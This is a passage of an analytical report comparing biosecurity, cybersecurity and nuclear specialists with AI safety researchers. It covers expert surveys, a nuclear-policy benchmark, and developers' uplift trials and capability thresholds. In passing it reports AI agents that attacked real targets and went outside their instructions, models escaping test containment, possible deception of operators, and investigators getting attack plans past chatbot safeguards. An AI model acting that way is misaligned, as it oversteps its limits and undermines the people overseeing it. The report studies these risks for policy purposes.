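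The American government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on these ideas. They also spread to Soviet officials, and the two governments eventually wrote them into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The experts were divided into factions but had enough in common to stand together against their intellectual and political rivals.

Like the arms controllers, today's AI specialists have to reason about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But the arms controllers defined the problem themselves, proposed a policy and persuaded officials to adopt it. NNSA's scientists examined whether a product might help spread nuclear weapons, a question that fitted their agency's existing mission. The scientists developed their own list of indicators, and it changed what Anthropic did, but it is a far smaller contribution than the arms controllers' new idea of how rival powers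 should treat each other.

Secrecy is probably part of the reason. An arms controller could defend a theory of deterrence in a book or lecture without describing how a warhead works, so other experts could criticize, improve or adopt it. A weapons scientist who discovers something important about a chatbot can't build support this way. Adler's account is also a reason not to give experts all the credit, because the government had to select their ideas and could have chosen others.

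### What deterrence scholars are doing now

Deterrence scholars could repeat this more easily than weapons scientists because much of their work is public, but many are still learning about AI. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that AI experts lack expertise in nuclear weapons and that the nuclear community isn't necessarily "on top of the frontier of AI breakthroughs".

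The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator tries to fill the second gap. The Institute for Security and Technology chose 26 mid-career specialists from more than 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). They include American military officers, NATO and UN officials, academics and people who work on verifying treaties. The programme offers technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area and sessions on policy problems. After the group's week there, the institute's Catherine Murphy called in *Two Black Boxes* for more shared knowledge between AI developers and nuclear policymakers.

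The Accelerator also brings the two kinds of nuclear specialist together. Five of its members work for NNSA or at Livermore, Sandia and Y-12, which are part of NNSA's weapons complex. They can't share secrets with colleagues who lack clearances, but they can discuss what AI models do and what kinds of test are worth running. By Cross's measures, regular meetings and common training could make the specialists a more cohesive community, though one short programme is too little to show that this has happened.

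Other scholars have started to test models themselves. On 3 December 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI released a benchmark of how AI models answer questions about nuclear policy. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), specialists wrote 151 scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping their spread. The researchers collected about 380,000 responses from eight models.

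The models differed most over how far to escalate a conflict. Some recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time, and others only 8%. Models that behaved alike in a crisis often differed on arms control, so a model's results on one subject are a poor predictor of its results on another.

When the researchers asked an escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts on average. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Still, an official who asked once could easily mistake a chance answer for the one the model usually gives.

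Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, changing the rate by roughly 8 percentage points at most, and the effect was not statistically significant for five of the eight models. The gap between countries might reflect prejudice in the training data, or a reasonable judgement that a weaker state would rely more on its nuclear weapons. Scale AI says it can't distinguish between these explanations using the benchmark.

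NNSA's weapons scientists can often tell whether a technical answer is correct, but they can't publish the answer key. Scale AI and CSIS can publish their benchmark's scenarios, but nobody has a correct answer to whether a state should escalate in an imaginary crisis. They therefore recommend that testers repeat each prompt, change the order of the options, vary the country and check whether the options omit a response the model would otherwise have given. These checks measure how stable a model's advice is, but its quality remains open to debate among specialists.

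## Whether the specialists share the beliefs and aims of AI safety researchers

A nuclear weapons scientist can help build a safeguard for a chatbot without having any opinion on whether AI systems might escape human control. Specialists in all three fields can therefore work with AI safety researchers for years without joining their field. By Haas's criteria, joining also requires sharing the field's values, its beliefs about what causes harm, its tests of validity and its policy aim.

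AI safety researchers disagree about a lot, but most of them hold something like the following position. Preventing a catastrophe matters a great deal even if the catastrophe is unlikely. It could come from people who misuse AI models, or from models that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. Experiments on today's models are evidence about more capable ones that don't exist yet. Developers should test, contain and monitor their models and, some researchers would add, slow down. The three security fields compare with that position roughly like this:

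| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Nuclear security and arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Mostly shared | Partly shared | Mostly shared |
| Causal beliefs | Many worry about misuse; few state a view on loss of control | Some open doubt about loss of control before July 2026 | Long concern with accidents; few state a view on loss of control |
| Tests of validity | Partly shared | Different, but closer since July 2026 | Different |
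| Policy aim | Large overlap | Overlap on securing and containing models | Small overlap |

These are judgements from patchy evidence, and the evidence is patchiest for cybersecurity.

### The forecasting tournament

The widest comparison of experts' beliefs about these dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast various disasters, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

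The median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from particular causes were much lower:

| Cause | Specialists in that subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% |

Specialists and superforecasters differed most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their figures was larger for biology. The AI specialists' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', and the biology specialists' was about 84 times. So AI specialists weren't unusual in being more alarmed than generalists about their own subject.

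The table doesn't show what biologists thought about AI, because the institute's summaries compare superforecasters only with the specialists in each subject. The 3% therefore comes from AI specialists. One clue about the other specialists is that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. That could come from shared beliefs about causes, or just from a gloomy temperament.

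Williams reports that biology specialists and superforecasters made fairly similar forecasts about particular events, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, although their overall forecasts were far apart. Perhaps one group didn't reconcile its overall forecast with its forecasts for particular events. But Williams also suggests that the specialists may have had other events in mind, such as an AI system intentionally releasing a pathogen. If so, some of them already saw a form of loss of control as a risk and included it in their biological forecasts.

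Even then, most biosecurity specialists might not agree. The institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety researchers came to their subject through this movement. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the 14 biology specialists were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 answered the final survey, so the 1.01% in the table is the median of their answers. Williams expects that they were more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be.

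Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts for AI.

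Two groups that share tests of validity should be able to name a result that would make one of them change its view. That was hard here because their short-range forecasts differed little, so few near-term events could show who was right. Disagreements about biology were even harder to discuss because the organisers left the questions on catastrophic pathogens out of the team discussions, as written arguments might have become information hazards.

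### A survey of people already working on AI risk

A larger and more recent survey is of limited use for comparing the fields because the researchers grouped people by the AI risks they claimed to know about, not by their original profession. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Eighty-four claimed expertise in "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", a category that could include a virologist, a hacker and a policy adviser. On average, each respondent claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 topics.

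To take part in the survey, respondents needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 respondents, 269 had at least two years' professional experience of AI risk. A biosecurity specialist who had never worked on AI could not have taken part, so the survey can't show how far such specialists' beliefs and aims differ from those of AI safety researchers.

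The survey's respondents, who work on AI risk, gave an average 21% chance that the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no further precautions. The average was about 17% for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. The two figures come from overlapping but different groups of respondents, so the gap means little. A virologist who worries only about misuse shares one of the main concerns of people who study AI risk full time.

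Respondents could have meant very different outcomes by "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of other kinds. Cybercrime already costs roughly $500 billion a year, according to the estimate Anterola and colleagues used. A respondent who expected AI to add a fifth to that could have chosen "catastrophic" without expecting anyone to die, and an AI safety researcher who had extinction in mind might have chosen the same category.

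### Biosecurity specialists

Of the three fields, biosecurity is closest to AI safety in its values. The Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, works on events that could permanently cripple or destroy humanity, including pandemics and nuclear war, and an AI safety organisation could have the same purpose.

Biosecurity specialists disagree among themselves about how much advances in AI add to biological risk. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which is part of effective altruism, asked biosecurity experts whether these advances had changed their priorities. Its *Anonymous answers* contains twelve replies from policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, all in mid-career or later, only some of whom belonged to the movement. One called the idea that language models increase access to dangerous biology "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", but worried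 about specialised design tools. Another had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist. A third had shifted to working on AI and biology and saw an urgent need for action.

None of the twelve experts mentions an AI system that escapes control. They were asked about biological risk, so this isn't evidence that they reject the idea, but it does suggest that a specialist can think hard about AI and biology without bringing up loss of control. The interviews took place about a year before publication, and the experts were judging models far weaker than today's, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

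*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a more recent source from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), discusses loss of control directly but briefly. It includes three papers written for the participants in a June 2025 roundtable in Washington, which brought together more than 50 experts on AI, biology and policy. FAS held the roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In one of the papers, Yong-Bee Lim of FAS writes that human intention may not alone determine how AI affects the world, because systems might "operate with intent" themselves. He calls this a concern to explore in the future. Even the paper from the AI safety side, by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, is mostly about misuse. It covers malicious users, dangerous data, gaps in regulation and arms races between states, and has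 no section on loss of control.

The two fields agree more about what makes a test valid. Roundtable participants complained mainly that evidence arrives too late. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. METR, an AI safety organization, has the same worry, so it wants laboratory trials about every six months. Participants also wanted to publish general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. But biosecurity specialists still disagree about tacit knowledge, and so about how much any written test can prove.

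In Haas's terms, most of these specialists look like allies of the AI safety field, not members of it.

### What biosecurity bodies ask for

The same few policies come up repeatedly. Teran, in *NTI*, describes two working groups that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, convened in autumn 2024. More than 50 people from large AI companies, universities and biosecurity bodies took part. One group wanted to limit who can use AI tools that design biological parts, and to screen the tools' inputs and outputs. It also discussed recording details of how a design was made, which could help a DNA company judge what a customer intends. The other group wanted regular scans for new dangers and shared systems for outside evaluation of models.

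After its roundtable, FAS listed five options:

- a fast government programme to measure uplift
- longer-term research on AI and biological risk
- stronger screening of DNA orders
- access to biological AI abilities that depends on the level of risk, with monitoring for unusual use
- better coordination between government departments

FAS says that including an option doesn't mean participants endorsed it. Participants did largely agree on having several layers of defence, including preparations to limit the damage when prevention fails.

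AI safety researchers can support nearly all of these measures. Outside evaluation helps them because testers with access to a model can look for deception as well as dangerous knowledge. Screening DNA orders would hinder both a terrorist and an AI system that tried to obtain a pathogen without anyone's instructions. A biosecurity specialist who considers the second case absurd still has enough reason to want screening. 80,000 Hours found at least four experts who wanted controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical DNA, and one of them thought this might work better than regulating AI.

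Preparedness depends even less on beliefs about AI. Vaccines and early detection help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack, so they would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. Biosecurity specialists also have useful experience of how detection goes wrong. BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks in cities, raised false alarms because of harmless natural microbes, and people lost trust in it. Monitoring AI agents for rare bad behaviour will probably run into a similar problem.

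The overlap does not extend to measures that make sense only if the model itself might be the adversary. AI safety researchers want to know whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, and they want developers to monitor the AI agents working inside their own companies. Limiting public access does not stop a model from misbehaving before release. Some also want AI development to slow down. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but none of the five options from the roundtable it paid for involves slowing down. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours considered it unrealistic to expect AI developers to stop, and preferred to give them tools for working safely.

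Agreement on policies is therefore weak evidence of shared beliefs. Stronger evidence would be a biosecurity body asking for something it had no biosecurity reason to want, such as monitoring of a developer's internal coding agents. NTI's working groups have not asked for anything like that, and the FAS options do not include it.

### Why cybersecurity professionals stay apart

No survey seems to have asked cybersecurity professionals in general what they think about loss of control. Their field is very large, and much of it deals with ordinary theft and fraud, so they are less likely than biosecurity specialists to share a commitment to preventing catastrophe. What follows is partly inference from how they work and what some have written.

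Security professionals tend to believe in a flaw when somebody demonstrates it. For years, AI safety researchers could offer mainly laboratory experiments and arguments about future systems, and security engineers had some reason to group these with the exaggerated claims they hear from vendors every week. That may be why Sinha and colleagues, in September 2025, still saw so little risk from systems that act against their developers' intentions.

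Computer security specialists also start from an attacker, usually a person or a state with a motive. A model that causes harm when nobody has attacked anything doesn't fit this way of thinking very well. Kaufman found that computer security people distrust secrecy, so they may be uncomfortable with a field that treats some of its knowledge as too dangerous to publish. They are also busy with the growing number of flaws in today's software, which leaves them less attention for a future system that might deceive its makers.

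The incidents of July 2026 weakened the objection about demonstrations, because AI agents attacked real targets without a malicious user. A sceptic can still deny that the incidents were loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people regained control without any extreme sacrifice, and can see them instead as failures of containment with a familiar remedy. An AI safety researcher would agree about what happened but reply that the agents' willingness to go outside their instructions is what matters, since more capable agents may be harder to stop.

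For now, that disagreement makes little practical difference. Security professionals and safety researchers would both isolate test environments, limit the credentials an agent can use, protect model weights from theft and require a quick way to stop a run. They would disagree about a model that escaped containment in tests but caused no damage. The security professional might repair the containment and carry on, while the safety researcher might want the developer to stop until somebody could explain the model's behaviour.

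### Nuclear specialists

The best recent evidence on nuclear specialists' priorities comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. People who spend their careers on a danger of this size share the AI safety field's concern with unlikely catastrophes.

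The nuclear specialists' preferred policies have little to do with AI, and supporting them requires no particular view of it. They most favoured a secure communication network for leaders of nuclear-armed states to use in a crisis, and "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident. The median expert thought that the network would cut nuclear risk by 25%, that the reviews would cut it by 20%, and that six policies together would halve it.

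Like AI safety research, failsafe reviews deal with disasters that no person intends. Nuclear specialists have long worried about wars started by a false alarm or a misunderstanding, so they don't need persuading that a complicated system can cause a disaster by accident. A biosecurity specialist who thinks mainly about terrorists might resist that idea. But AI safety researchers also worry that an AI system might try to keep itself running or mislead its operators, which a faulty warning system doesn't do. A deterrence scholar might want humans to make every launch decision because software makes mistakes, and still doubt that software could have aims of its own.

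Many AI safety researchers readily put probabilities on unprecedented disasters, but Williams and colleagues observe that nuclear specialists have been cautious about doing so, and consider this understandable because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The experts who took part in their study weren't hostile to it, though. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

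According to Adler, arms controllers once formed an epistemic community with its own theory and policy. Their successors have less need than biosecurity specialists to identify with AI safety. The Accelerator described earlier may bring some of them closer to the field, but it teaches them about AI to improve nuclear policy, not to recruit them.

### People and institutions between the fields

Some specialists now have lasting ties to AI risk work, whatever their beliefs. SecureBio employs laboratory scientists to test AI models, and these scientists also argue publicly, on their own initiative, that common assessments underestimate the danger. Their lasting work and public position are both signs of joining the field, as described earlier. However, their published arguments are about biology, so they do not show whether the scientists share the field's beliefs about loss of control.

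RAND employs or publishes biologists who study AI, and some of its researchers worked with SecureBio on the recount of the Active Site trial. AISI tests biological knowledge, hacking and uncontrolled behaviour within one institution. A shared employer gives specialists and safety researchers a chance to meet outside formal projects, but it doesn't prove that they do. Such contact is one of the things Cross looks for.

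Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, works across the fields. He directs the FAS programme that held the roundtable on AI and biology, and Williams and colleagues interviewed him for the nuclear survey. This doesn't show that he has adopted the beliefs of AI safety researchers, and a programme on global risks would have reason to study AI and biology in any case.

Movement between jobs would be stronger evidence. One expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews knew several people who had left biosecurity completely for AI within the previous year, and thought this might be a mistake if it lasted, because biosecurity needed them. This account is second-hand and anonymous, and the AI work could have been of almost any kind. But people give something up when they leave a field, so these people had probably changed their minds about what mattered most, or at least about where they could be useful.

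There doesn't seem to be a study of how often security specialists and AI safety researchers write papers together. Individual author lists can overstate collaboration between the fields. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues has 188 authors, including people at the University of California's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, at Cisco's AI security business and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to study loss of control, but many of them are listed because they answered the questionnaire. A proper study would have to count repeated collaborations and check what each author did before working on AI.

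The fields also share some funders. The Future of Life Institute paid for the FAS roundtable and its report. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much AI safety research, supported the nuclear survey. Funders can bring together people who would never have met otherwise, but they can also make a field look more interested in AI safety than it is, because specialists who want a grant have a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms.

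### Whether the separation is a loss

One reason to bring the fields together is the shortage of people who know both. Oliver Stephenson of FAS writes, in another of the papers for the roundtable, that few people can keep up with both AI and biology. One of the 80,000 Hours respondents estimated that only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on problems involving both. Specialists and safety researchers who work apart also tend to repeat mistakes that the other group has already learned to avoid. AISI's decision to leave internet access open during its hacking test is probably an example.

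The case for separation is that a warning counts for more when it comes from someone who wasn't already expected to give it. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that three invented reviewers examine a model:

| Reviewer | Warns about dangerous models | Warns about harmless models | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if she gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed worrier | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
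| Independent specialist | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Committed sceptic | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |

The worrier catches the most dangerous models, but her warning barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous, because she also warns about most harmless ones. Her reassurance is strong evidence that a model is harmless. A developer should take the sceptic's warning seriously but can learn almost nothing from her silence. Kathleen Vogel, a sceptic about AI and biological weapons, sat on the Active Site trial's board. A finding of large uplift would have been more persuasive with her name attached than with only the names of people who had predicted it.

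Working outside the AI safety field doesn't by itself make a specialist more credible, since she may have strong opinions of her own. Her view is useful because her mistakes are different from the field's. Agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence if they come from the same circle than if they learned the subject in different places. When experts from existential-risk organisations agree with AI safety researchers, nobody can tell whether they reached the conclusion independently or heard it from the same people.

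Specialists can learn how AI models work without adopting the AI safety field's beliefs, and the shortage Stephenson describes is mostly one of knowledge. But those beliefs are sometimes useful. OpenAI's isolated environment might well have satisfied a conventional security reviewer. A reviewer who expected a capable model to look for a way out would have had more reason to ask what the agents could reach and whether a single unknown flaw could let them out.

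## How much say consulted specialists have

A specialist's finding affects a model only after other people act on it. The developer compares the finding with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, and then decides how to release the model. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an unusually well-documented example. Claude Opus 4 was the company's first model to get the stronger safeguards that its policy requires for models that might help people build weapons.

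| Step | Who took it for Opus 4 | What specialists could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Anthropic, after consulting biosecurity specialists | Which dangers and which kinds of help to study |
| Grade the answers | In the main trial, the consulting firm Deloitte | The scores |
| Set the threshold | Anthropic | Some of the reference scores |
| Decide on safeguards and release | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing directly, though the two might ask for comments |
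| Publish | Anthropic | Little that outsiders can see |

### The rules for Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company chose which dangers to prioritise after commissioning research and talking to domain experts, forecasters and other developers. Specialists therefore had some influence on that choice, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

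The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Staff would write up the test results for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision, and no specialist could veto it. These two would generally ask outside experts for comments to improve later assessments, and when the stakes were high they would "likely" ask before deciding. They also had to tell the board before going ahead.

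### A trial that could not rule out danger

Anthropic describes the main experiment, an uplift trial, in the Opus 4 system card, the technical report it published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet group's score.

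Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but the company concluded that it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The company puts the internet group's average at 25%, give or take 13 percentage points, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the ratio to 2.8. With the internet group at 25%, no result could have reached the upper line, so the trial could only reassure the company or leave it unsure. Even perfect scores for everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gap of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gap was 75.

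The other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks that Deloitte, SecureBio and another firm had helped to develop, Anthropic took a score above 80% as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold and one below 50% as a sign that it had not. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. Every participant in the uplift trial also made at least one critical mistake.

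Specialists had more freedom in the red-teaming. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days, with no fixed pass mark, and reported on whether releasing each one without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk in certain parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

These findings came too late to cause the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. Tests of Sonnet 3.7 had contributed to the decision, since they showed some improvement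 on tasks related to biological weapons. The tests of Opus 4 gave the company further reason to go ahead. To change the outcome, the specialists would have had to find something far more reassuring, or something so alarming that ASL-3 was not enough.

Specialists had a clearer effect on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. Those Anthropic consulted, at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, stressed that a model could help mostly with long processes, over many exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on preventing techniques that reliably bypass a model's protections across a whole subject, and worried less about single facts that anyone can look up. This advice came before the tests and got less attention, but it probably influenced the final product more.

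Adding safeguards against a danger that nobody has ruled out is easy to defend when their burden is small compared with the harm they could prevent. Suppose that safeguards work perfectly, and that leaving them out of a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as the burden of adding them. They are then worth having if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The drawback, as with the nuclear classifier, is that outsiders can't infer from the safeguards what the specialists found. Anthropic said openly that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

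### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI did something similar two months later when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology under its own framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), an Economist article, lists Google as another company that took such precautions in 2025.

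The two companies differed mainly in how they labelled their models. Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold and added the protections anyway, while OpenAI put its model in the higher category and explained that the evidence was incomplete. A reader who sees only the label "High capability" could easily mistake it for a specialist's finding. OpenAI also made the final decision internally, where a safety group of the company's own staff advises its leaders.

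### The Claude Mythos trials

By April 2026, Anthropic's trials had moved from beginners to biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave each biologist 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

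| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is rough because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

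The Economist's article reports that Anthropic's models helped experts work much faster and write better protocols. The trial can't show that they worked faster, because everyone had the same number of hours. The evidence on speed comes from a separate exercise in which more than a dozen specialists questioned the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Several said it compressed weeks of reading across different subjects into one session. Many also noticed that it tended to suggest complicated plans over simple ones and rarely challenged a bad assumption.

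Readers who find these results reassuring can point out that every protocol would have failed. An attacker needs a protocol with no critical failures, so a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 makes no difference, and even with a perfect protocol the attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. More cautious readers can answer that the errors are becoming fewer, that an outside expert might correct those that remain, and that the model did about as well alone as with a biologist.

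A rough calculation shows why both have a point. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 6.6 failures per protocol would give about a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none. An average of 4.3 would give about 0.7%, still tiny but some 27 times as high. At 1.8, the average below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, the chance would be 15%. Real errors are not independent, so these percentages are not reliable estimates, but they illustrate how the chance of success can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

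Anthropic chose between these readings. For known biological and chemical weapons, it took the cautious view, finding it hard to be confident either way about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied strong safeguards. For new kinds of weapon, it took the reassuring view and concluded that the model was below the threshold. The specialists supplied ratings and error counts, the company's own subject experts wrote the analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

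None of this determined who could use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners because of its hacking ability, and the company notes that its scaling policy had not required this restriction.

The rule for combining the specialists' ratings is also somewhat questionable. Anthropic would have taken the ratings as a meaningful sign of the more dangerous ability only if at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had given the model a 4. In a panel of 15, four such ratings would not have been enough. Requiring several makes sense if high ratings are mostly mistakes, but each specialist knows a different subject, and perhaps only one of them could recognise a rare and dangerous insight. Nobody gave a 4, so the rule did not affect the result.

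### A threshold that changed

As of April 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" capable attackers, such as teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of this, because they make such people more productive in general. It said it meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably reword the policy.

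In June Anthropic judged that the next model, Mythos 5, was also below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to its April definition of a model above the threshold. By September it was using a different definition, under which a model crosses CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

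The new wording is clearer, and there are good reasons not to count every general gain in productivity. But the developer rewrote the test while its models were getting close to failing it, and a new definition can change the conclusion drawn from a specialist's rating of 2 or 3 even when her opinion hasn't changed.

An exercise in the September system card shows how much is still left to judgement. Anthropic had five teams plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Each team paired biologists with people skilled in using language models. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the other three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded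 that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

This looks like a model substituting for scarce experts. Anthropic still put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. That may well be right, since defending a crop differs from designing a weapon and the generalists had doctorates. The company also kept extra restrictions on the model's use for sensitive biology. But outside specialists had no vote on the decision, and a panel of them might have weighed the same evidence differently.

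### When specialists choose the question

Biosecurity specialists have also told developers and governments which questions to ask. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues focused on models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, which had received less scrutiny than chatbots. They noted that the few published safety studies mostly tested language models and made different assumptions about which threats mattered.

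Pannu and colleagues first recommended testing for abilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. A list of forbidden organisms is easy to follow, but it goes out of date and can make people feel safer than they are. Biologists had learned this from decades of arguing about which of their own experiments were too risky. The second recommendation was to start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because an outbreak that spreads from person to person has no natural limit, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which pays more attention to small and common accidents. Developers who follow this advice might also overlook an attack that kills hundreds.

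Five of the eight authors work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which made similar proposals to the US government. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) answered a request for advice from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The government had written the questions, but the centre didn't simply accept them. It objected to the definition of the models in question, which covered only those that help with "novel" sequences or structures, because nobody can easily establish when a design is new. It also proposed criteria for choosing which models to examine:

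- models whose developers claim abilities that specialists consider dangerous
- models trained on highly sensitive biological data
- models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a figure from a 2023 presidential order

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted the government or another outside body to provide standard tests so that each developer didn't have to invent its own. The companies would then no longer have chosen which question to test. A month later, Pannu and colleagues report, the incoming administration revoked the order, which ended the duty to report models above the computing limit. The specialists had more say over the question than anyone Anthropic consulted, but they had no more control over the decision.

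AI developers don't choose the questions that the US Government Accountability Office investigates for Congress, and they can't withhold its findings. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that the office's investigators worked out detailed plans with four public chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) despite their safeguards. The investigators were testing whether the safeguards on public products worked, whereas Anthropic's trials were run without safeguards to find out what a model could do.

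The result is independent but still not easy to interpret. The Mythos protocols were detailed too, and all of them would have failed, so it takes expertise to judge whether a plan is viable. A detailed plan also isn't evidence of uplift without a comparison group.

### Pay, secrecy and borrowed authority

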